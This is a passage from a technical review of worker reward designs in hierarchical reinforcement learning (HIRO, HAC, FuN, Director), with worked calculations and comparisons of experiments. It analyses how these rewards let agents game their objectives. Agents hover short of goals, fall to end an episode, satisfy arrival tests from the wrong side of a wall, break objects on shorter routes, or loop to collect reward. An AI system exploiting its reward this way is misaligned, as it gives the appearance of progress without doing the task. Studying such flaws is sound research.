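In tasks that need contact, such as pressing a button, a robot arm that stops 0.1 units short fails just as it would a whole unit away. With a distance reward, though, stopping 0.1 units short loses it only 0.1 per step, or 1 over ten steps, which is a tenth of what the worker behind the wall lost.

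If contact had no side effects, pressing the button would still earn the arm slightly more than hovering, 0 instead of $-0.1$. But if each press makes the arm spring back, so that its average distance from the button is 0.15, pressing earns $-0.15$ on average and hovering becomes the better choice. Closing the last tenth of a unit adds only 0.1 to the reward, so a small disturbance can outweigh it.

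Hovering becomes far more attractive when the reward is positive and stops on arrival. Suppose the worker earns $1-d$ on each step, where $d$ is its distance from the subgoal, and nothing after it arrives. A worker one step away can arrive at once and earn 1, or hover at a distance of 0.1 for ten steps and earn $10\times 0.9=9$. Its best plan for a ten-step window is to hover for nine steps and arrive on the last, which earns 9.1. Without a time limit it never arrives, because hovering forever is worth $0.9/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 1 for any discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.1.

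The formulas $1-d$ and $-d$ differ only by a constant of 1 per step. If every policy collects reward for the same number of steps, the constant doesn't change which policy is best. But if the reward stops when the worker reaches the subgoal, the constant gives the worker a bonus for each step it delays.

HIRO's reward is never positive, so it offers no such bonus. Director's reward can reach 1, when the state matches the goal exactly, but its worker keeps receiving reward after the match. In the example, if the reward continued after arrival, a worker that arrived immediately would earn 10 over ten steps, more than it would earn by hovering.

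Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, prove a general version of the hovering result for an agent without a manager, in the setting of spacecraft docking. Their model has a state just outside the docking area that pays $R$ per step, and a goal state that pays nothing and ends the episode. Waiting outside forever is worth $R/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that waits for $k$ steps and then enters gets only

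$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

which is smaller for every finite $k$. With $R=0.9$ and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 90, and entering after ten steps is worth about 8.6.

Arora and colleagues also cover a goal that keeps giving reward after entry. In the training method they study, breaking a safety rule shrinks all future rewards, as if the episode might have ended there. If the reduction is 30% per step inside the docking area and zero outside it, hovering outside yields more total reward even when its reward per step is only about 2.3% of the goal's. They fix this by adding a second reward of 1 for every step within the docking tolerances, which the safety rule doesn't shrink. Entering is then better as long as hovering gives less than 1 per step.

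The simulated spacecraft behaved roughly as the proof predicts. On one platform, agents trained without the remedy entered the docking area in 53.8% of episodes, but spent only 1.4% of their time there and never completed a docking.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar case, also without a manager. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent played Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned by a neural network. The agent received reward for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to the key. Finishing the level would have ended the game and its rewards, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

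### Ending the episode to stop the losses

Negative rewards can create the opposite incentive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how agents that learn from demonstrations put off finishing the task when rewards are always positive, and try to end the episode quickly when rewards are always negative. The second bias can make an agent look competent in a simple environment, because finishing the task is the only way to end the episode. It does harm where the agent can also end the episode by dying.

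A distance reward is negative until the worker arrives, so here too the worker can score higher by ending the episode early. Take an ant that starts 5 units from its subgoal and walks 0.5 units per step. Its distances after each step are 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and so on down to 0, for a total reward of $-22.5$. If falling over ends the episode, an ant that falls on its first step gets a total of only $-5$. At this walking speed, falling on the first step gives a higher total than walking to any subgoal more than 1.5 units away.

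This can happen only if a fall ends the episode. In HIRO's maze tasks, the episode continues after a fall, so a fallen ant keeps losing reward. In its apple-gathering task, a fall does end the episode, so the incentive would exist there if training treated the fall as the end of the worker's losses. Any such incentive evidently did not dominate, since the best HIRO policies averaged about three more apples than bombs per episode.

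### Thresholds and walls

A goal-reached reward gives credit only when the worker passes a test for arrival, so a partial pose or a spot just short of the subgoal gets nothing unless it passes. The test itself can be exploited. Suppose a wall is 0.4 units thick, the subgoal lies 0.05 units beyond it, and the worker counts as having arrived within 0.5 units. A worker pressed against the near side is 0.45 units from the subgoal, so it passes from the wrong side of the wall.

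HAC's step penalty gives the worker more reward for going to the wrong side. If the worker can reach the near side in two steps, its total reward is $-1$, because the step that reaches the subgoal has a reward of 0. If it walks round to the far side in eight steps, its total is $-7$.

HAC penalises its manager when the worker misses a subgoal during a test, but here the worker has passed, so the manager receives no penalty. The manager can still learn that this subgoal leaves the robot on the wrong side of the wall, and choose a different one, because its training data include the state the robot actually reached.

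How much tolerance is safe depends on the layout. In HRAC's grid worlds, the worker passes if it is within half a cell of the subgoal in each direction, so it must be in the right cell. HIRO's maze uses a much looser test for success at the whole task, which is being within 5 units of the target. This is harmless because the dividing wall is 8 units thick and the nearest point on the wrong side is 12 units from the target. In a building with ordinary walls, the same tolerance would be useless because it could count positions on the wrong side of a wall as success.

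An arrival test can also ignore what the agent does after it arrives. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective based on first arrival gives the agent no reason to slow down, steady itself or stay. An agent that passes through the target at full speed scores better than one that brakes. The paper instead counts an arrival only after the agent has matched the goal for a set number of consecutive steps.

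HAC's subgoals can include velocities, which gives a designer another way to require the robot to arrive under control. This works only if the velocity tolerance is tight enough to rule out arriving at high speed.

### Damage along the way

Suppose a robot can reach its subgoal by a direct route that takes four steps and knocks over a stack of glasses, or by a safe route that takes six. Under HAC's reward, the worker gets $-3$ for the direct route and $-5$ for the safe one, so it takes the direct route and breaks the glasses.

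A reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise leads to the same choice with any discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a value of about 0.970 and the safe one about 0.951. Without discounting, the worker would be indifferent between the routes and would still have no reason to spare the glasses.

A distance reward also favors the direct route. If that route passes through distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the safe one through 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, their rewards total $-6$ and $-14$. Once discounting applies, the worker chooses the same route under all these rewards, but the designs differ in whether the manager detects that choice.

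In HAC, Levy and colleagues require the manager's reward to be "independent of the path taken at lower levels". This requirement follows from how they train both levels at the same time. While the worker is still learning, the results of any given subgoal keep changing, so the manager would be learning from outdated experience. HAC avoids this by changing the subgoal in the stored experience. If the manager asked for state A and the worker ended up in state B, HAC records that the manager asked for B and got it, as it would have with a perfect worker.

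This edit specifies where the perfect worker would have finished, but its route is unknown. Levy and colleagues therefore make the manager's reward depend only on the state reached and the final goal. The reward is $-1$ if the robot has not reached the goal and 0 if it has, apart from the penalty for missed subgoals. Both routes end at the subgoal within the worker's window, so the manager receives the same reward for each, and neither level's reward takes the glasses into account.

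The manager's reward might reflect damage that shows in the resulting state and makes the rest of the job harder. If the robot bends a leg on the way, later subgoals may take longer, and each extra one adds another $-1$ to the manager's reward. A designer could also penalize broken glass that is visible in the state at the end, since such a reward would still not depend on the path. But a collision that leaves no trace in the state, or harm that doesn't slow the robot down, doesn't affect the manager's reward.

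Training the manager as if its worker were already perfect also has a problem, because a worker that is perfect by its own reward takes the four-step route through the glasses. More training would make the worker cause this damage more reliably.

The reward for HIRO's manager is the sum of the task rewards over the whole window, so it includes any penalties the worker incurs on the way to its subgoal. In the apple-gathering task, for example, the manager's reward drops by 1 point if the worker walks over a bomb. Director's manager also sums the task rewards within each window.

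HIRO handles the changing worker differently from HAC. It replaces the subgoal in an old record with one that would make the current worker likely to repeat the recorded actions. It keeps the recorded task rewards, so the manager learns how much task reward its current worker tends to earn.

The manager can respond to the damage only by choosing another subgoal, because it cannot correct the worker directly. Suppose the task gives a penalty of 1 per step and 20 for damaging the glasses, and ends when the robot reaches its destination. If the manager sends the worker straight there, the total penalty is $4+20=24$. To steer it along the safe route, the manager can first set a waypoint halfway, three steps from the start. With a ten-step window, the worker then waits at the waypoint for seven steps before it gets its next subgoal, so the journey takes 13 steps instead of 6. The total penalty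 is 13, which is still much lower than 24.

If the penalty for breaking the glasses is only 5, the total penalty is 9 for going straight there and 13 for using the waypoint. The manager then does best to let the worker break them, although the safe route, taken in one go, would have had a total penalty of only 6. With these numbers, the manager avoids the damage only when its penalty is more than 9, whereas a single policy trained on the task reward would avoid any damage with a penalty of more than 2.

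## Calculated cases: directional rewards

The weaknesses of a directional reward come from the cosine used to calculate it. The reward has no target point, so a worker can't collect it by hovering beside one.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. To get the inner product, we multiply matching coordinates and add the results. For $(3,4)$ and $(1,0)$, it is $3\times 1+4\times 0=3$. The lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees. Doubling the first vector to $(6,8)$ doubles both the inner product and its length, so the cosine is still 0.6.

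FuN compares the worker's movement with the goal direction. Director compares the worker's current state with the goal state, treating both as vectors from the origin of the latent space. Suppose the worker moves from $(5,0)$ to $(5,1)$ and the goal vector is $(0,1)$. The movement is also $(0,1)$, so FuN's cosine is 1. The new state $(5,1)$ is nearly at right angles to the goal, so the cosine between them is about 0.2.

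### Full reward for a crawl

In FuN's reward, the length of the movement cancels out. If the goal is $(1,0)$, steps of $(0.01,0)$ and $(1,0)$ both have a cosine of 1 with it. Averaging over ten lags doesn't change this, because a worker that moves slowly but straight in the goal direction has a cosine of 1 over every lag. A worker that takes a first step of $(1,0)$ and then halves its step each time would earn the maximum reward on every step but never travel two units.

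The crawl earns more than a run if speed costs accuracy. Suppose a fast worker drifts sideways by 0.2 for every unit it moves forward. Its cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.2^2}}\approx 0.98$$

so it covers 100 times as much ground as a worker that crawls perfectly straight at 0.01 per step, for slightly less reward.

FuN's worker also receives the task reward, which can make speed worthwhile. If both workers moved equally straight, any task reward for reaching a place would break the tie in favour of the faster one. With the drift, the better choice depends on how far away the task reward is. In most of the Atari experiments, Vezhnevets and colleagues gave the worker a discount factor of 0.95 and drew the weight on the directional reward at random between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, running gives a higher return only if a task reward of 1 lies within about 35 steps. Beyond that, the worker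 loses more alignment reward on the way than it gains from the discounted task reward.

### Changing only the easy feature

Suppose the latent space has two features, an easy one such as the position of a robot's gripper and one that the task depends on, such as the position of a block. The manager's goal is $(0.9, 0.44)$, which has a length of almost exactly 1. A worker that moves only the gripper earns 0.9, while one that moves only the block earns 0.44. When the goal has length 1, a worker that changes a single feature earns that feature's coefficient in the goal.

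A perfect worker would change both features in proportion and earn 1. A worker that has learned to move only the gripper already earns 0.9, so it can gain at most 0.1 more. If an attempt to move both earns 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, it must succeed more than 90% of the time to earn more on average than moving the gripper alone.

The manager can reduce the reward for moving only the gripper by turning the goal towards the block. With a goal of $(0.44, 0.9)$, that movement earns 0.44. This gets harder with more features. If a goal gives equal weight to 100 features, a worker that changes 99 of them correctly but does not move the block still has a cosine of 0.995.

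Agents without a manager show the same preference. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe earlier methods whose simulated robot arms learned to move the gripper in many directions but ignored the object on the table. They explain that easy skills alone could fully satisfy those methods' objectives.

One of those methods rewards the inner product of movement and direction. Unlike the cosine, this rewards longer movements, which can favour the easy feature even more. Suppose the gripper can move 1 unit per step and the block only 0.1. With the goal $(0.9, 0.44)$, moving the gripper alone at full speed gives an inner product of 0.9, and moving both at full speed gives 0.944, so moving the block adds only about 5%. The cosine at full speed is 0.94, and the worker can raise it to 1 by slowing the gripper to about 0.2 units per step, in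 proportion to the block. In this respect the cosine is the better reward, because the worker must make progress on the block to earn the maximum reward.

### Earning reward in a loop

Because the reward doesn't depend on step length, many short steps forward can outweigh one long jump back. Under a simplified reward that uses only the last step's cosine, the worker can take nine steps of 1 unit along the goal direction and then jump 9 units back to where it began. The nine steps earn $+1$ each and the jump earns $-1$, for a total of 8 over ten steps. The worker can repeat this forever, earning an average of 0.8 per step with no net movement.

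FuN averages its reward over ten lags, so the worker earns no net reward from this particular loop. Over a full cycle, the average includes every pair of positions twice, once in each order, and the two terms cancel. At the tenth lag, the worker is back at the same position, so its movement is zero and the cosine is undefined. If that cosine is counted as 0, the average reward is also 0.

Longer loops still yield a positive reward. In a loop with 99 steps forward and one jump back, a comparison with the previous step spans the jump once in every 100 steps, and a comparison with the state ten steps earlier spans it ten times. Averaged over the ten lags, 5.5 comparisons in 100 equal $-1$ and the other 94.5 equal $+1$, so the average reward is 0.89.

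| Steps in the loop | One-step cosine, per step | FuN's ten-lag average, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

These figures assume that the goal direction stays fixed and that the worker can jump back in a single step. They also depend on the steps differing in length. If every step has the same length, the one-step cosines around any closed loop add up to zero, because the forward and backward movement cancels.

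A jump back is plausible in a game, for example when a character dies and restarts at the entrance to a room. In one of FuN's test mazes, the agent returns to the start whenever it collects an object. Looping is the right behaviour there because the task is to collect as many of the rewarded objects as possible.

Even where a jump is possible, a worker that can keep moving forward earns 1 per step, more than any of these loops. Looping is the better option only when the worker runs out of room ahead and can't take smaller steps. The manager also has to keep setting the same direction, and because it learns from the task reward, it might stop doing so if the loop earns no task reward.

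The plain inner product avoids the problem almost entirely. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) use it in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* to train agents without a manager. The reward for each step is $(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z$, where $\phi$ maps states to the latent space and $z$ is the direction. When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, leaving $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z$.

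The worker in the ten-step loop earns 9 on the way out and loses 9 on the jump back. Discounting leaves it a small net gain because the rewards come before the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever gives a discounted return of about 4.5, compared with 100 for continuing in a straight line. Under the one-step cosine, the same loop returns about 81. Multiplying the $\phi(s_{t+1})$ term by the discount factor would make the reward an exact shaping term and remove the net gain.

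Training a latent space to keep neighbouring states close together does not necessarily rule out the jump. METRA, another method without a manager, aims for a latent space in which consecutive states are at most 1 unit apart. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA's training enforces this limit only on average, with a mean squared step length of 1. A loop of nine steps of one third of a unit and one jump of 3 units fits that average exactly. METRA's own reward is an inner product, so the loop would earn nothing from it, but the loop would still earn a cosine reward in the same latent space.

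Some designs also avoid negative rewards for moving the wrong way. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bases its worker reward on FuN's but in effect adds 1 to the cosine. This keeps the reward between 0 and 2, so that workers aren't penalised early in training for not following goals that are still meaningless. The ten-step loop then earns 1.8 per step instead of 0.8, and a movement at right angles to the goal earns 1. The ranking of these behaviours doesn't change if the episode length is fixed, but a worker that can prolong the episode gains reward by doing so, even while moving sideways.

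### What the manager learns from a direction

The same blindness to length affects how FuN's manager learns. After $c$ steps, training adjusts the manager's goal $g_t$ along

$$A_t\,\nabla_\theta\, d_{\cos}\big(s_{t+c}-s_t,\;g_t(\theta)\big),\qquad A_t=R_t-V_t$$

where $\theta$ stands for the manager's parameters, $R_t$ is the return that followed and $V_t$ is the return that the manager expected. If the return was better than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the latent state moved. If it was worse, the update turns the goal away. Suppose the goal pointed north, the worker went east, and the return was 5 when the manager expected 3. Next time, the goal in that state will point a little further east, although the worker disobeyed.

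Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a transition policy gradient. They treat the manager and worker together as one policy that picks the state $c$ steps ahead. The standard formula for improving such a policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_t-V_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t)\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the worker ends up in $s_{t+c}$ when it starts in $s_t$ with the goal $g_t$. The manager can then learn from where the worker ended up, without modelling the actions in between. But it needs a formula for $p$.

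FuN assumes that the worker's direction of movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions. For a direction $u$ and a mean direction $\mu$, both of length 1, its density is

$$p(u)=C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu^\top u}$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how tightly directions cluster around the mean, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because both vectors have length 1, $\mu^\top u$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The logarithm of the density is therefore $\kappa$ times this cosine, plus a constant, and substituting it into the standard formula gives FuN's update.

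FuN in effect sets $\kappa=1$, so a movement in the goal direction is only $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as likely as one in the opposite direction. A different fixed $\kappa$ would only rescale the update. It matters more that the distribution ignores the movement's length. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026), which uses the same distribution to predict the directions of image features, points out that the model would ignore the difference between two classes of image if their feature vectors differed only in length.

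Distance affects the learning of FuN's manager only through the return. Suppose a task reward lies 5 units north in the latent space. One worker covers the 5 units in ten steps and collects the reward, while a second moves only 0.1 units north and collects nothing. Any goal has the same cosine with both movements. Suppose also that the goal points slightly east of north and the manager's predicted return is between zero and the full reward. The first worker's return is higher than predicted, so the update turns the goal towards north. The second worker's return is lower than predicted, so the update turns the goal further east, even though north was correct. A goal that already points exactly north doesn't change in either case, because the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Once the predicted return has fallen to match the second worker's, the update is zero for any goal.

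A HIRO manager could compensate for a slow worker by setting a more distant subgoal. FuN scales every goal vector to length 1, so its manager can't do this.

Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that their assumption becomes more accurate as training proceeds, because the reward uses the same cosine and pushes the worker's movements towards the goal direction. This argument applies only to direction, since nothing in the reward makes the distance larger or easier to predict.

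### Lingering and overshooting in Director

Director's states and goals are vectors with 1,024 coordinates, and its worker normally receives no task reward. Hafner and colleagues considered a plain cosine between state and goal but objected that it is 1 for any state in the goal's direction, however close to the origin, and that a small movement near the origin changes the direction a lot.

Suppose a worker can move 0.15 units per step and has just received the goal $(0,1)$, with eight steps before the next goal. From $(0.1,0)$, it can reach $(0,0.1)$ in one step and earn a cosine of 1 on all eight steps. From $(1,0)$, it needs ten steps to reach the goal in a straight line, so the next goal arrives first, and the cosines over the eight steps add up to about 4.9. Over a series of goals, a worker that stays near the origin can therefore earn far more than one that goes to each goal and matches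 its length.

The strength of this incentive depends on how the worker is trained. Director's value estimate is calculated as if the current goal will last, so it doesn't include the benefit of being well placed for the next one. Even without that benefit, a worker near the origin has no reason to leave, because it already receives full reward in a state that can be very different from the goal.

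The unnormalised inner product has the opposite effect. A state in the goal's direction but three times as long earns three times as much as matching the goal, so the worker gains by overshooting. The reward also depends on the goal's length, so matching a goal of length 5 earns 25 and matching one of length 1 earns 1. Dividing by the square of the goal's length makes every exact match earn 1, but the worker still gains by overshooting.

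Director instead uses what Hafner and colleagues call the max-cosine:

$$r_t=\frac{g^\top s_{t+1}}{m^2},\qquad m=\max\big(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert s_{t+1}\rVert\big)$$

This equals the ordinary cosine multiplied by the shorter length over the longer one. It reaches 1 only when both the direction and the length match. For states in exactly the right direction and a goal of length 1, the three rewards are:

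| State | Plain cosine | Inner product | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × goal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 × goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × goal | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

The plain cosine gives the worker no reason to leave the first row, and the inner product rewards it for moving to the third row or beyond. Only the max-cosine is highest at the goal. Stretching the whole latent space also leaves the max-cosine unchanged, whereas a distance reward would grow. Later systems, such as those in *MRS* (2025) and *DHP* (2025), reward their workers in the same way.

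The max-cosine has its own flaw on the opposite side of the origin from the goal, where moving further away can raise the reward. A state exactly opposite the goal and equally long earns $-1$. Shrinking it towards the origin raises the reward, but so does lengthening it, and at three times the length the reward is $-1/3$. A worker that starts slightly beyond the $-1$ point and improves by small changes could therefore drift away from the goal, although it can never earn more than 0 by doing so.

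The max-cosine also doesn't solve the easy-feature problem. If a goal gives equal weight to all 1,024 coordinates, a worker that matches 1,023 of them and leaves the other at zero earns 0.999, even if the task depends on that one.

### Why designers still use directions

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can usually make some progress along one, wherever it starts, and directions still have that advantage. In *When to Re-Plan*, the "worker" is a network that updates its own hidden state. The paper gives a similar reason for using a direction, which is that an exact target would be brittle because the network's internal dynamics keep changing during training. The directional term helps only when its weight is small, and too much weight makes the model worse at its task.

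A direction also keeps its meaning in new places. Park, Choi and colleagues tested this with a point that moves on a plane, again without a manager. Their agent reached a goal by repeatedly choosing the latent direction from its current state to the goal. The comparison agent had learned skills tied to absolute positions. Both reached every goal within 10 units of the centre along each axis. When goals could lie up to 80 units away along each axis, the directional agent reached 92% of them and the comparison agent 15%. The gap can't be attributed to directions alone, because the directional agent's reward was the inner product, which also taught it to travel far, and it had trained from varied starting points while the comparison agent always started from the centre.

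One compromise is to reward the worker for matching both the direction and the length of a vector. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that a reward of this kind, based on the error between the requested and actual latent movement, gave a much weaker signal for alignment and made training from scratch hard.

Squared error shows how this can happen. Let the requested movement have length 1 and the actual movement length $\ell$, at an angle $\alpha$ to it. The reward is

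$$-\big(1-2\ell\cos\alpha+\ell^2\big)$$

Early in training, movements are short. With $\ell=0.1$, a movement in the right direction earns $-0.81$ and one in the opposite direction earns $-1.21$. The difference is 0.4, whereas the cosine would give a difference of 2. Standing still earns $-1$, so moving earns more only if $\cos\alpha$ is greater than $\ell/2$. A worker that takes full-length steps has to be within 60 degrees of the right direction to earn more than it would by standing still.

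## Experiments that swap one worker reward for another

Calculations show which behaviour a reward formula favours, but training may never produce it. A few papers have trained the same system several times, changing the worker's reward and keeping most of the rest the same. The best-known comparisons date from 2017 to 2022. They mostly report how well the whole system did its task, which is only indirect evidence about the worker.

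### Distance against direction

In the HIRO paper, Nachum and colleagues compared a distance reward with a cosine reward on four tasks for the simulated ant:

- In Ant Gather, the ant earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb. The episode ends after 500 steps or when the ant falls.
- In Ant Maze, it walks through a U-shaped corridor. The target moves around during training, but the test always puts it at the far end, just across the dividing wall from the start.
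- In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into a position that obstructs the path. It has to go around the block on the left and push it to the right.
- In Ant Fall, a chasm lies between the ant and its target. The ant has to push a block into the chasm and walk across it.

In the last three tasks, the task reward at each step is minus the ant's distance from the target. An episode succeeds if the ant is within 5 units of the target on the 500th and last step. Nachum and colleagues trained each version of the system ten times, for 10 million steps each, and averaged the scores of the best policy from each run. The Gather column gives apples minus bombs, and the others give success rates.

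| Worker reward | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, in positions (HIRO) | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Cosine, in positions | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Distance, in learned features | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine, in learned features, with FuN-style manager training | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FuN's official code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues rebuilt its main components inside HIRO's code. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, the cosine row is a fairly clean test of the reward formula. It is a weaker test of FuN itself, because FuN's worker also receives the task reward, which they don't list among the components they rebuilt.

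The paper reports the spread around each average as a standard error, but some of these figures are too large to be standard errors. The cosine version scored 0.16 ± 0.33 on Ant Maze. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.16 can't have a standard error above about 0.12, so the 0.33 is probably a standard deviation. On that reading, the cosine reward worked occasionally. At least two of the ten Ant Maze runs must have had some success, since a single run can add at most 0.1 to the average. On Ant Fall, one run with a 70% success rate and nine complete failures would produce the reported score of 0.07 ± 0.22.

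One possible reason for the poor results is that the cosine reward ignores the distance in the manager's subgoal. In Ant Push, the ant has to move far enough left to clear the block and then turn. Without control over distance, the manager can only change the direction at the next window.

On Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a version of FuN whose goals were points in the latent space rather than directions. They adjusted the worker's reward to match but don't give the new formula. This version learned to some degree but scored well below the directional one. Both workers also received the task reward, so the experiment tested each subgoal reward only in combination with it.

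The two papers also report results differently. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly drawn training settings and plotted the average score of the best five, while the HIRO figures average all ten runs. A reward that works in one run out of ten would therefore look good in FuN's plots but poor in HIRO's, and this may be true of the cosine reward on the ant tasks.

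### Inner product against distance, without a manager

Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, compared two rewards for training a low-level ant policy on random goals, with no manager. Their own reward is the inner product of the goal and the change in the ant's state over ten steps, and the other is a Euclidean distance like HIRO's. After training, they sampled 2,000 paths from each policy, divided the floor into 1,024 squares and counted how many squares the paths touched. Over four runs per reward, the policies trained with the inner product touched more squares.

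The two versions had different goal spaces. A distance reward needs a valid range for every coordinate, because the designer has to decide how far away a target may be. For the distance version, Kim and colleagues used HIRO's hand-set ranges and, like HIRO, left out velocities. The inner-product version needed no ranges and used the whole state, including velocities.

The test also treated the two policies unequally. Kim and colleagues varied only the two horizontal coordinates of the goal and set the rest to zero. An inner-product reward ignores coordinates whose goal is zero, but HIRO's formula, in which a goal is a desired change, penalizes any change in them. The distance policy therefore had to cross the floor while losing reward whenever its legs left their starting pose.

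Measuring coverage favors the inner-product reward, which encourages the ant to go as far as it can, while a distance reward encourages it to stop at the target. Kim and colleagues also used coverage to choose the training settings for their low-level policy. The experiment is good evidence that an inner-product reward makes an ant cover more of the floor, but it doesn't establish that the ant follows subgoals more accurately.

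Kim and colleagues also varied how often they measured the inner product, and this result is easier to interpret. Measuring over ten steps gave drastically better coverage than measuring at every step. Yet without discounting, both versions give the same total reward if the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, as it did when they trained the policy. For example, if the goal has length 1 and the ant ends up 30 units further along the goal direction, the reward totals 30 whether they measure progress at every step or spread each ten-step change over its ten steps. The totals match for any path, so both versions have the same best policies.

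Training used a discount factor of 0.99, but that changes the totals only slightly over ten steps, so the gap must come largely from how easily the policy could learn from each signal. A difference in results between two reward formulas in any of these experiments could have the same cause, even if neither formula gives the worker a bad incentive.

### Four formulas in Director

Hafner and colleagues compared four worker rewards in Director's space of 1,024 learned features: max-cosine, plain inner product, inner product divided by the squared length of the goal, and negative Euclidean distance. The first three did well across the tasks, and negative Euclidean distance did substantially worse.

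The plain cosine was not among the four, so this experiment doesn't test their worry that it would keep the worker near the origin. The experiment does provide some evidence about overshooting, because Director performed well even with the two inner products that reward overshooting. The manager may have learned to choose goals for which overshooting did no harm, or the features may have left little room to overshoot, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

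Hafner and colleagues suggest that inner products did better because a feature set to zero in the goal adds nothing to the reward, whatever its value in the state. Under a distance reward, the worker has to bring that feature to zero as well.

A goal of $(1,0)$ shows how far this explanation goes. Two states match its first feature, and one of them also has a 1 in the second:

| Reward | State (1, 0) | State (1, 1) |
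|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1 | 1 |
| Inner product divided by squared goal length | 1 | 1 |
| Max-cosine | 1 | 0.5 |
| Negative Euclidean distance | 0 | −1 |

The two inner products ignore the second feature, but the max-cosine falls because the extra feature makes the state vector longer. Director also did well with the max-cosine, so the freedom to ignore features can't be the whole explanation.

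It's also unclear how often Director's goals contain zeros. The manager chooses a compressed code, and a decoder trained to reconstruct states the agent has visited turns it into a full vector of features. If a code contains little information about a feature, the decoder's best prediction is roughly that feature's average, which may or may not be near zero. For future work, Hafner and colleagues suggest masks that would let a manager specify only the relevant parts of a state.

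The distance reward's sensitivity to feature scale doesn't explain the result either, because Director did well with the plain inner product, which is even more sensitive to scale.

### Why HIRO and Director point in opposite directions

HIRO did better with a distance reward than with a cosine, and Director did better with inner products than with a distance. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the papers tested different alternatives to distance. HIRO's cosine compares the worker's movement with a direction and ignores how far it moves. Director's three successful formulas compare the worker's state with a goal state, and all of them depend on vector length.

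The coordinates also differ. HIRO measures distance between positions, so when an ant walks 1 metre straight towards a target on open floor, the measured distance falls by 1 metre. Distance between learned features may not behave this way. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) examines LeWM, a model that represents an environment in a single learned space. In a two-room navigation task, the distance between the features of two places rose over a short physical range, then approached the value expected for two unrelated random vectors. Beyond that range, a distance reward would barely change as a worker moved closer to its target.

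How designers train the features affects how closely feature distances match real differences in the task. With a jointed arm, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.19 between LeWM's feature distances and the actual differences in joint angles, compared with 0.56 for a learned space meant for long-range planning.

This could explain why distance works better in positions than in learned features, but not why inner products beat it within the same features. If a state and a goal both have length $L$, then

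$$\lVert g-s\rVert^2 = 2L^2(1-\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The distance, the inner product and the max-cosine then rank all states in the same order. If distant states look like unrelated vectors, the cosine between them is near zero wherever the worker goes, so it gives no more guidance than the distance.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, used features from five pretrained vision models to predict the results of a robot arm's actions, and chose actions whose predicted results looked closest to a target. When they scored closeness by cosine and looked five steps ahead, the scores ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away. Switching to Euclidean distance did not extend that range.

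Physical distance had a similar limit. Even with an exact simulator and the true distances of the hand and objects from the target, the planner's success rate fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. These figures don't carry over directly to Director, because the planners had a short lookahead and a trained worker has a value estimate that can account for later rewards.

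Two reward formulas can rank states identically but still reward different parts of the approach to the goal. For vectors of length 1, the cosine rises by 0.17 and the distance falls by 0.13 as the angle to the goal shrinks from 90 to 80 degrees. Over the last 10 degrees, the cosine rises by only 0.015 while the distance falls by 0.17. A distance reward therefore puts much more weight on an exact match than a cosine reward does. That may be useful for an ant's position, but Director's decoded goals are approximations that the worker may be unable to match exactly. This could have put the distance reward at a disadvantage, although Hafner and colleagues did not test it.

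Other results are hard to explain by the difference between positions and learned features alone. HIRO's table comes close to the right experiment, since it includes both rewards in both kinds of space. But both versions with learned features scored almost zero, so the results don't show which reward is better in that space. Nachum and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of a useful signal at the start of training, when the features are still meaningless.

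A distance-type reward can also work in learned features, as it did in Nachum and colleagues' later work on goal representations. Kim and colleagues describe that worker reward as a Huber loss, a variant of Euclidean distance. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, an inner product beat distance in raw coordinates, though with all the differences described above.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter could train one system with every formula in both positions and learned features, and choose tasks easy enough that no version scores zero throughout. Two smaller changes to Director would test particular explanations:

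- The experimenter could compute the Euclidean distance only over features that are not close to zero in the goal. If Hafner and colleagues are right, this should remove most of the gap.
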